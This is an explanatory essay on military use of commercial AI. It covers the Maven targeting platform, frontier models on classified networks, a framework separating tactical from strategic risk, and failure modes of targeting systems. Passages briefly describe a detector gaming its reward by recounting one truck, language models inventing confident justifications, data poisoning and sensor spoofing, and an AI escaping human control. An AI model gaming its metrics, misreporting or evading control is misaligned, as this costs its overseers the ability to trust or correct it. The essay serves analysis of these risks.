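# Dual-Use AI in Defence: Tactical Risks, Strategic Risks and Military Competition

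## Dual-use AI and what armed forces do with it

Dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes. Nuclear material is the classic case. Uranium with a low share of the isotope U-235 fuels power stations, while uranium with a much higher share is used in bombs. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer case. The term refers to computer systems that do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as recognising an object or drafting a plan. Armed forces now use AI to search satellite pictures, find targets, steer drones and track cargo flights, and much of that software began as a civilian product.

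Unlike uranium, which has a handful of uses, the AI models in many of today's military programmes have no fixed use. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard study group, traces these models to 2017, when Google published a design called the transformer. Before then, developers usually trained a model for one job, so a model that read X-rays could not plan a convoy. The transformer made foundation models possible, which learn broad patterns from very large amounts of data and which customers then adapt to their own needs. The same model can answer complaints for a shop and summarise reports for an intelligence staff.

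AI also differs from nuclear technology in who develops it. States built the first enrichment plants, and for much of the twentieth century military money also paid for inventions that civilians later adopted. Clapp (2025), in *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, lists radar, the internet and satellite positioning among them. AI mostly moves from civilian to military use. Private companies design the chips and train the models for commercial markets, and Clapp points out that the costly development of even the most advanced chips depends mainly on civilian buyers.

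Training a leading AI model takes scarce engineers and large amounts of computing power and data, but the finished model is a file, and copying it costs little more than the storage. Each additional kilogram of enriched uranium, by contrast, has to go through the plant like the first. A file also can't be weighed or counted, which makes any agreement harder to verify. A state too small to train its own model can license one from someone else, which the Belfer Center paper notes became possible once Google, Meta and OpenAI dropped their early bans on military use.

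Even a cheap copy of an AI model needs expensive computers to run. At a conference in September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary at the Pentagon, called computing power one of its biggest challenges, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

### From a commercial laboratory to a headquarters

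The best-documented case of commercial AI reaching the armed forces is that of Claude, a large language model (a foundation model that works mainly with text) from the American company Anthropic. Businesses and private users buy Claude for office work and programming. It reached American military headquarters through Palantir, a data-integration company. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes most of the steps.

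Secret data cannot go over the public internet, so Claude has to run inside closed military systems to handle it. The Pentagon grades these systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 holds sensitive but unclassified data, Level 6 goes up to secret, and Level 7 supports highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude onto classified networks, and Anthropic became the first of the leading AI companies to operate there. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on contract documents obtained through a lawsuit, which commit the companies to building prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".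 Those prototypes became the basis of the tools now on the classified networks.

Palantir then gave Claude access to data by connecting it to the Maven Smart System, a software platform that grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Maven combines satellite imagery, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified intelligence. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used 179 sources. Claude's commercial training included none of this data, and without it the model could provide no more information about an enemy brigade than a well-read civilian could.

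The staff officer sees the data on a live map. AI models that specialise in images find possible targets in drone or satellite video and put yellow boxes around them. The language model lets the officer ask questions in ordinary English. A former chief technology officer for Maven, whom CSIS quotes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, said language models can also process thousands of these detections, look for patterns over time and help develop possible courses of action.

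In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user selects a target that the software has detected. Maven then shows which aircraft or other weapons are nearby and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike, and watches the result through the same sensors. The language model runs in the headquarters software, not in the missile. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its models (the Department of War is the Pentagon's secondary title). According to the document, the models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safeguards and security-cleared engineers on hand, and the company does not put them on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's onboard computer.

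The Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven after a dispute over contract terms. By September 2026, Maven's users were working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon kept Palantir's platform. The general model can therefore be replaced, but not quickly. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, said that connecting a model to classified systems takes far more work than putting software on a public cloud.

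### What the systems are for

Intelligence analysis is the oldest of the large uses, and armed forces use AI for it because they collect more data than analysts can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the firm's imagery. Project Maven's image models first count vehicles or flag buildings, and people then check the labels. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Maven, recalled that before such tools analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are from memory, but it is plausible that collection took up most of analysts' time.

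The same platform, Maven, also supports the next step, targeting. Here it is a decision-support system, software that gathers, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. In the American war with Iran, Operation Epic Fury, which began in February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. An assessment of earlier exercises found that a cell of roughly 20 people with Maven could match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Exercise results may not carry over to war, and all these figures measure only speed and volume, but they are hard to dismiss as evidence that a small staff can now process far more targets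 than before.

Autonomous drones carry the AI software on board. Humans still pilot most military drones remotely, while AI takes over particular tasks such as navigation or recognising a vehicle. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Belfer Center paper describes American projects in which one operator directs several uncrewed aircraft that share data and adjust to each other. According to the technology site 3DTested, which relays reporting by others, a Pentagon strategy memo from January 2026 named a project called Swarm Forge for autonomous drone swarms. The site also reports that a separate programme aims to field more than 200,000 one-way attack drones by 2027, with the first 30,000 costing about $5,000 each. A one-way attack drone flies into its target and explodes, but it need not be autonomous, so the 200,000 figure is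 not a count of autonomous weapons.

Cyber operations, which involve breaking into computer networks or defending them, are the hardest use to document. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes Anthropic listing "cyber operations" among the things national security agencies used Claude for, but gives no details. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) says slightly more about defensive work, mentioning a collaboration with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help network defenders.

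Logistics gets less attention than any of these uses, but its time savings may be the clearest. US Transportation Command moves troops, cargo and casualties around the world. During the Iran war, it seated its data specialists next to the operations staff and had them build tools on Maven, with a first working version due within 24 hours. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said they produced about 33 apps in two weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). One picked out incoming State Department cables that affected bases or overflight rights. Another summarised the last day's movements and delays for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people several hours.

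### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. The Congressional Research Service takes its definitions from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

A weapon with a human in the loop engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, such as a guided missile that a pilot fires at a chosen vehicle. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, as with some guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. An example would be a munition that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects.

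American policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people assume it does. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can meet that standard by studying the area, judging that the weapon will act lawfully there, and then releasing it to operate alone. In the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven, a person selects the target and gives the order, so a human is in the loop. As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon had put any leading general-purpose model inside an autonomous weapon.

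### How far five countries have gone

The United States has gone further than any other country in its publicly known military use of AI. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and every American combatant command (the headquarters that run operations for a region or a function) already used it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and one companion platform. By Clapp's figures, the Pentagon's entire unclassified AI spending in 2024 was about $1.8 billion, though the two categories may not match exactly.

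GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform for everyday work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that eight companies would deploy their AI on classified networks. It also reported that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in five months and had set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. But one official told Vincent in September that on GenAI.mil "I can't build agents", and that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home did the work of four hours on government systems. Either access varies widely between offices, or the department counts fairly simple tools as agents. The user numbers show how widely GenAI.mil has been used, but much less about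 how heavily anyone relies on it.

China publishes far less about how its armed forces use AI. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" links the civilian AI sector to the armed forces, and the law requires companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request. The Belfer Center paper reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. China is also developing autonomous vehicles and drone swarms meant to overwhelm missile defences. Some analysts think its military spending on AI equals or exceeds the Pentagon's, but this is an informed guess because the budget is opaque.

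Russia was well behind both in April 2025, when Clapp reviewed its programme. It had a ten-year plan centred on autonomous weapons and a goal of automating 30 per cent of its military equipment by 2025. Secrecy made it hard to tell how well any of it worked in the field. That assessment is about twenty months old, and Russia may have made progress since then, given how much recent combat experience it has.

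Clapp calls the war in Ukraine an "AI war lab", the first international conflict in which both sides developed and used military AI. In Ukraine's best-known early success with AI, its forces used a commercial Palantir tool to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, which helped them aim long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. Israel is one of the more advanced middle powers in military AI. It has used two systems in combat, Lavender and Gospel, which process satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to support targeting.

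### Levels of war and deterrence

Military writers divide war into three levels. The tactical level is the single fight, such as one crew striking one target. At the operational level, commanders combine many fights into a campaign in one region. At the strategic level, governments decide what a war is for, whether to begin or end it, and what to commit to it. In the Iran war, one strike on one launcher was tactical, the 38 days of strikes were a campaign, and the decision to go to war was strategic. AI is used at more than one level. The Pentagon wants its command software to serve all three, and Stanley told the September conference that his job was "no longer just the tactical use cases", because the department also had to learn how to supply a war that lasts for months.

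In peacetime, the main strategic purpose of armed force is deterrence, which means persuading an opponent's leaders not to attack because they would fail or lose more than they could gain. Deterrence works only while those leaders believe that the defender is able and willing to respond.

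## What makes a risk tactical or strategic

Officers can usually say which level of war a decision belongs to. Risks are harder to classify, because a mistake by one drone crew can do damage far above the crew's level, and some dangers don't involve a mistake.

There are at least three ways to classify a risk as tactical or strategic. A level test classifies it by where its triggering event happens, so any risk that starts in a single fight is tactical. A reach test classifies it by how far the harm spreads, so harm that stays inside one operation is tactical and harm that changes relations between states is strategic. Under a remedy test, a risk is tactical if one armed force could reduce it by changing its own software, training or orders, and strategic if it stays high until rival states act together. The choice of test matters because the three can classify the same risk differently.

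### Four cases

Suppose the image software in an attack drone mistakes a clinic for a barracks, and the drone hits it. This is a single strike, and the harm, though terrible for the people inside, goes no further than the neighbourhood. The air force can retrain the software, add a second sensor or have an officer check each target. The risk is tactical on every test, though it would not be if the drone had hit a foreign embassy.

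The risk from a drone that strays over a border is harder to classify as tactical or strategic. In *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Puscas describes a surveillance drone patrolling near a contested border. It has navigation software as a backup in case someone jams the satellite signal. The software fails over a mix of mountains, lakes and villages, and the drone flies into the neighbour's airspace while tensions are high. The neighbour may mistake this for an attack and immediately respond with force.

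If the drone carried a bomb and the neighbour had nuclear weapons, the event would still be a single flight, and the fault would be much the same as at the clinic, with software misreading the ground. But the harm could reach both capitals, and neither armed force would control the whole risk.

An air force controls only some of the factors that determine how often its drones cause a border clash. In a hypothetical case, it flies 1,000 drone sorties a year near the border and one in 500 strays across, making about two incursions a year. If one incursion in 20 draws fire, the two countries can expect a clash about every ten years. The air force can halve that rate on its own by making the navigation twice as reliable or by flying half as often. But the chance that an incursion draws fire depends on what the neighbour believes about the drone and on whether anyone can telephone to explain.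 In a crisis that chance might rise to one in two, which would mean about one clash a year with the same drone and software. Accidental wars have been fairly rare, as Puscas notes, so most clashes would presumably not lead to war.

No one can tell from the machine alone how far the harm will reach. Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that escalation will depend on the target, the damage and the casualties, not on whether a system uses AI. Experts at a workshop in Washington considered an imagined mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, to striking back, and thought a nuclear burst to disable the drones politically unacceptable. This was one discussion among people with nothing at stake, so it is weak evidence of how a frightened government would act.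 Puscas, by contrast, cites research by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg indicating that people see some technologies as more escalatory than others even when the effects are comparable. If so, the neighbour might react more or less sharply to an autonomous drone than to a lost pilot.

A submarine-tracking system can be dangerous even when it works as intended. Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles on submarines so that they could still hit back after a surprise attack. Nuclear deterrence rests on this ability, called second-strike capability. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) consider what happens if AI becomes good enough at collecting and combining data to find weapons that used to be safe, including submarines. Their owner would fear losing them early in a war, so in a crisis it would be under pressure to escalate first, even if its aims were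 purely defensive. The fighting that followed need not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

Each detection is routine work for a patrol crew, so the level test classifies the risk as tactical, which is clearly wrong for a change in the nuclear balance. Engineers cannot remove the risk by fixing the tracker, because it does what the navy ordered. The navy could decline to build it, but its government would probably want the rival to decline as well, and neither government could easily inspect the other's software.

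Finally, small targeting errors can add up over a war. At an illustrative error rate of 1 per cent, the 13,000 targets of the 38-day American campaign in Iran would include 130 wrong ones, or more than three a day. A slower staff with the same error rate and a tenth of the targets would hit 13 wrong ones. Each of the 130 errors resembles the clinic example, and an officer who reviews a single day may see nothing unusual in three mistakes, but together they could drive away an ally or bring a neighbour into the war.

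In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a RAND Europe study for the British government, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) observe that much of the research has kept to the tactical level, but accept that tactical effects may accumulate into strategic ones. An armed force can still correct its targeting without outside help, but no single crew can, because doing so requires counting errors across the whole war.

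| Case | Level of the event | Reach of the harm | Who can reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone hits the wrong building | Tactical | One place | One armed force |
| Weapon strays into a nuclear-armed neighbour | Tactical | Possibly both countries | One force for the straying, both states for the reaction |
| Submarine tracker works as designed | Tactical, for each detection | The nuclear balance | Mostly the rivals together |
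| Targeting errors add up | Tactical, for each error | The whole war, perhaps other states | One armed force, through its senior commanders |

The level test can't separate the cases because it gives the same result for every row. Sorting by type of weapon doesn't separate them either. According to Sulmeyer (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writers have long described cyber weapons as strategic, but armed forces and spies have almost always used them tactically. Attackers struggled to predict the effects and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale.

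### The working definitions

A tactical risk is a possible harm from how a military AI system or its users behave in a particular operation. A strategic risk is the possibility that military AI makes war, escalation or a failure of deterrence between states more likely, even if every system works as intended.

Tactical risk is defined by where the harm comes from, and strategic risk by what happens between states, so an event that meets both definitions can and should count as both. Strategic risks can arise even if every system works, but they can also arise when a system fails. The clinic is only a tactical risk and the submarine tracker is only a strategic risk, while the straying weapon is both. The accumulated errors are a tactical risk, and they also become a strategic risk if they make a wider war more likely.

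Definitions based on reach alone would be simpler but hard to apply, because often nobody knows how far a harm will spread until it has spread. They would also treat the straying drone as a purely diplomatic problem, although better navigation is part of the remedy. Definitions based on remedy alone would change as relations between states changed, and they would poorly fit any risk that one state can halve but only two together can remove. The remedy test is more useful after a risk has been classified, for dividing up the work of reducing it.

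A tactical risk can do more harm than a strategic one. If targeting errors killed thousands of civilians in a war that never spread, the risk would still count as tactical, while a strategic risk might persist for decades without killing anyone. Calling any very bad risk "strategic" would be closer to ordinary speech, but it would obscure whether the problem calls for repairing a system or managing a rivalry.

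The definition of strategic risk also does not settle whether armed forces should adopt AI quickly or slowly. A state with no military AI can face a strategic risk if a rival's leaders become convinced, because of their own AI, that an attack would succeed. Black and colleagues therefore argue that responsible governments must adopt AI fast enough to deter and defeat aggressors, and carefully enough to control it.

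### Accident, misuse and structure

Researchers who study AI risk in general more often sort it by cause. Misuse means someone uses AI unethically, usually with malice, such as by faking a video to disrupt politics or turning a small drone into a bomb. An accident means the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the system or the system fails. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the circumstances of a decision in ways that pressure even competent, well-meaning people to make dangerous choices.

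Their historical example is railways. According to one prominent interpretation of 1914, interlocking railway timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the timetables mattered.

The categories differ most clearly in how the harm can be prevented. A government can counter misuse by trying to change the culprit's motives or by cutting off access, and it can reduce accidents by demanding more careful or more competent engineers. Changing any one person's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this kind of risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

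This is close to the remedy test, and the submarine tracker is both a structural risk and a strategic one. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe also count monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy as structural risks, and these need not bring states closer to war. Strategic risks can also come from accidents, such as the straying weapon, or from misuse, such as releasing a forged recording of a president ordering an attack during a crisis.

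Structural pressure can also cause failures in a single operation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A defence contractor preparing for an imminent demonstration faces a similar temptation to disable a safety feature, and a drone may hit a clinic as a result.

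Some researchers dislike this vocabulary because it seems to imply who is to blame. One view in the discussion under an online post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, was that a disaster caused by negligence should not count as an accident. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the Boeing 737 MAX disasters are "accidents" and people do blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The distinction between tactical and strategic risk avoids this dispute because it is used to assign work, not blame. For example, a bad strike is a tactical risk whether the crew was careless or unlucky.

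### UNIDIR's classification and the existential debate

Puscas's classification for UNIDIR is closer to the distinction between tactical and strategic risks. It divides risks into two clusters, risks of the technology and risks to global security. It is meant to help governments design confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification or a hotline that reduce mistrust without limiting weapons.

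The technology cluster contains three kinds of risk:

- **Safety risks** are unintended failures. A model that recognises ships may fail in unfamiliar weather, or a system that earns points for each military truck it detects may circle one truck and count it repeatedly.
- **Cybersecurity risks** are deliberate attacks on a model, for instance to copy it or to corrupt what it learns.
- **Human–machine interaction risks** arise when operators trust a system too much or too little, or misunderstand its limits.

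The global-security cluster contains miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Miscalculation means acting on a wrong reading of an opponent or a battlefield, perhaps because an AI system has summarised the intelligence badly. Escalation can be deliberate, or it can result from an accident or an act that one side thought harmless. Proliferation covers the spread of AI and autonomous weapons, and the use of AI to develop other weapons, including biological and chemical ones.

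Most of the technology cluster concerns tactical risk and most of the global-security cluster concerns strategic risk, though the two groupings don't match exactly. Puscas puts miscalculation under global security while noting that it can occur at every level, including the targeting of a single strike. Proliferation, also in that cluster, includes the spread of weapons to terrorists, who can do enormous harm without any breakdown between states. Conversely, a fragile model in a nuclear early-warning system is a technology risk, but a false alarm there could start a war. Puscas also says that the risks reinforce one another. This overlap does little harm in a catalogue, but a defence ministry deciding which risks it can fix alone also needs the remedy test.

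Another argument is between people who worry about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and people who worry about nearer harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Black and colleagues call this a false dichotomy for policymakers, who have the resources to work on both. It also sorts risks by size and date, which is different from sorting them into tactical and strategic. A nuclear war started by fear of a submarine tracker could come soon and threaten humanity's survival. An AI system that escaped all human control might end humanity without any war between states, so it would be an existential risk but not a strategic one.

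### The missing operational level

Military readers may object that two categories leave out the operational level, and the targeting errors show why it matters. At that level, the campaign's commander decides how many strikes to carry out each day and how much checking each one gets. The commander is also the person best able to notice the errors adding up.

Theorists have never agreed on the number of levels of war. *Just a Set of Labels?* counts two in the work of Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian writer on war, three in Australian doctrine, and five in the strategist Edward Luttwak's proposal. The US Army adopted the operational level only in 1982, and some soldiers regret that it did. In a monograph, Kelly and Brennan call the idea historically mistaken and wrong in theory, because campaign planning came to overwhelm strategy and pushed politics to the margins. Brett Friedman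 similarly argues in *On Operations* (2021) that the operational level needlessly separates tactics from strategy, and the reviewer in The Strategy Bridge's *Melting the SOT Snowman* thinks he makes the case successfully.

These critics are arguing about how armed forces should think and command, so they don't show that campaigns carry no risks of their own. A better answer is that the definition of tactical risk already includes campaigns, because it refers to harm in a particular operation, which can be one strike or 38 days of strikes. Importantly, an armed force can correct both its campaign commanders and its drone crews. The drawback is that "tactical" then has a broader meaning than it does in a staff college.

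### One soldier, one war

The more damaging objection is that tactical and strategic risks can't be separated. A frightened corporal who shoots the wrong family at a checkpoint can change the course of a war. Military writers call this soldier the "strategic corporal", and in a force with thousands of armed drones, any one of them could have the same effect. The blog essay *Pick a Level, Any Level* goes further. It accepts that the levels describe nested operations well enough, but argues that a war has only one outcome, and that separating tactical from strategic outcomes lets the losers claim that their own part went well. The strategist Colin Gray, quoted in The Cove, warned more gently that a hierarchy of levels can conceal how much each depends on the others.

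The distinction between tactical and strategic risks helps governments decide who should do what before anything has gone wrong. It can mislead people when they judge a finished war, because an air force should not congratulate itself on tactical success if its own strikes widened the war.

In the invented border example, the air force's engineers are responsible for the one sortie in 500 that strays, while leaders and diplomats on both sides are responsible for the one incursion in 20 that draws fire. A treaty would not improve the engineers' software, nor would laboratory tests persuade a frightened neighbour that the drone was lost. More testing of the submarine tracker could make matters worse, since a more reliable tracker is a greater threat to the other side's deterrent.

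The division of labour has exceptions. A state that fears a rival could find its submarines can reduce this strategic risk alone by making them quieter or building more, though the rival may respond with better sensors. If a neighbour jams satellite signals along the border, an air force may be unable to keep its drones on course without that neighbour's help, even though the risk is tactical. Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly argue that coordinated action is often the most effective policy for structural risks, but only sometimes the only effective one.

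## Tactical risks: how systems and their operators fail

A targeting system usually works in four steps. Sensors and databases supply data, a model turns the data into a label such as "missile launcher", an officer checks the label, and a commander approves the attack. An error at any step can go uncorrected through all the later ones. The later steps can even hide it, because a marker on a map looks the same whether its data dates from this morning or from 2013.

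### Conditions that differ from the training data

Developers train an image model on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The model learns whatever features separate the labels, including some unrelated to the object. If every tank in the training set stands on sand, the model may use sand to help identify tanks. When the army moves to a snowy forest, that cue disappears and accuracy falls. The software may give no warning, because it still assigns every object a label and a confidence score, and the score can stay high when the label is wrong.

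A model can fail when the conditions it meets differ from those in its training data, a problem engineers call distribution shift. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If it was trained on Houston, it might not work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is very different. Conditions can also change over time. Models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. War presumably changes habits at least as abruptly, for example when families flee in convoys or farm trucks start carrying soldiers.

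Several of the same researchers, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published a fuller study, *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025). It examines decision-support systems for commanders who run campaigns. It finds that combat data are scarce, which limits what any model can learn about war, and that researchers have adequately validated very few military models that go beyond physics. A program can calculate where a missile will land much more reliably than it can predict what an enemy commander will do next.

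Language models add another risk because one tool can be used for many tasks. Some early products looked like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a vehicle. Without clear limits, officers are likely to use such a tool for tasks it hasn't been tested on. It may also produce wrong information in confident prose, with a made-up justification. CSET based these findings on a review of advertised products and earlier research, so they show how systems could fail but not how often systems in service do.

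### Deception by an enemy

An enemy can also cause a distribution shift on purpose. Kunertova lists several methods, including corrupting the data a model learns from and blinding a drone's sensors or "spoofing" them with false signals. Simpler tricks may be enough. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days training a detection system on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree.

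A human sentry would have noticed people giggling inside a moving cardboard box. The system was trained on pictures of people walking, so it had not learned to link a somersault or a moving box to a person. This is an anecdote about a prototype, and engineers could easily train a newer model on boxes and somersaults. But the enemy can then try a different trick, and will probably not reveal it until a real attack.

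An enemy can also deceive a system by exploiting gaps in its data. CSET points out that sensor availability skews what a commander knows. Suppose drones can fly safely over only half of a front. The model will find most of its targets in that half, and an enemy who knows this can put decoys there and tanks in the other half.

### Old or wrong data

Even a perfect model will produce a wrong target if the record it works from is wrong. Suppose an analyst correctly labels a building as a barracks, but the soldiers later move out, a clinic moves in, and nobody updates the record. Years later, planning software copies the building into a list of possible targets. An officer checks that the coordinates match the record and finds that they do, and the strike hits the clinic.

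American targeting procedure can leave entries in the target database out of date. Specialised analysts designate a building as a target years in advance and under several layers of oversight, a former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The entry may then go unreviewed until planners consider a strike. Planners can use Maven, including its language model, to generate target lists from the database faster, but this does not update the entries.

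### Why most alerts can be wrong

When targets are rare, an officer can receive more false alerts than correct ones, even if the model performs well and the data are fresh. Suppose a system scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military targets. It detects 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. That produces 95 correct alerts and, from the 9,900 harmless objects, 198 false ones, so only about a third of the alerts are correct.

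Two reviewers with one hour have 7,200 seconds between them, or about 25 seconds per alert. That might be enough time to compare a vehicle with a reference picture, but not to find out who has been using a building since last spring.

| Situation | Alerts | Share that are right | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 293 | 32% | 25 |
| False-alarm rate halves to 1% | 194 | 49% | 37 |
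| Half as many objects, same mix | about 147 | 32% | 49 |
| Both improvements | 97 | 49% | 74 |
| False-alarm rate doubles to 4% | 491 | 19% | 15 |

Halving the false-alarm rate makes each alert more likely to be correct and gives reviewers more time to check it. Halving the workload or doubling the number of reviewers gives them even more time but doesn't make the alerts more accurate. Halving the share of real targets missed would give reviewers only two or three more correct alerts. The last row shows what a modest distribution shift might do. The system still finds 95 targets, so its users may not notice a decline, but four in five alerts are now wrong and reviewers have less time to check each one.

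The number of errors that get through depends on the reviewers. If they never reject a real target and catch nine in ten false alerts, about 20 harmless objects stay on the list alongside the 95 targets. If they rush and catch only half, 99 harmless objects stay, making up just over half the list.

The proportion of correct alerts can also fall during a war while the software stays the same. Once an air force has destroyed half of the 100 targets, the system flags about 48 of the remaining 50 and the same 198 harmless objects, so about a fifth of its alerts are right. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that, by July 2026, the head of US Central Command had told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. That list came largely from planning rather than live detection, so the arithmetic applies only loosely. Still,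 a headquarters that keeps looking for targets after the obvious ones have gone should expect a larger share of its finds to be wrong.

All the numbers in the example are invented, and real staffs usually compare several sensors and spend longer on doubtful cases. But 25 seconds may be plausible. In 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers described spending about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system marked for attack in Gaza. The officers said they knew about one in ten of its identifications was wrong. The Israeli army disputed the account, calling Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

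### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can develop even in careful people. An officer starts by checking every recommendation, but nearly all are correct, so the effort seldom reveals an error and the officer spends less time on each check. Eventually the officer is just confirming what is on the screen, and confirms a wrong recommendation as quickly as the others.

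Automation bias is therefore a bigger danger with a good system than with a poor one. If two thirds of the alerts are wrong, as in the example above, reviewers will soon distrust them and may dismiss real targets.

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, participants could see advice that the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. The researchers also varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

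In the experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. People also responded differently when the task was harder or the adviser was described as highly competent. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors, though the experiment did not test any course. Its participants were members of the public looking at pictures at home. Soldiers have more training but less time and more to fear, so it is hard to say whether they would do better.

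CSET adds that whole organisations can over-rely on a tool. Commanders may give a job less time and fewer people if software makes it look easy. The 20-person Maven cell in the American exercises saved a great deal of labour, but it also had far fewer people who might know that a building had changed hands.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The clearest combat case of people trusting a system too much predates today's AI. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and can fire on an operator's command or automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

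The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident report (2004), several faults coincided. The classification criteria covered missiles from all over the world, when they should have been based on those Iraq was known to have. The jet's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, which limited its picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide, and its training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

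Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how a ballistic missile that did not exist appeared on the operators' screens. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

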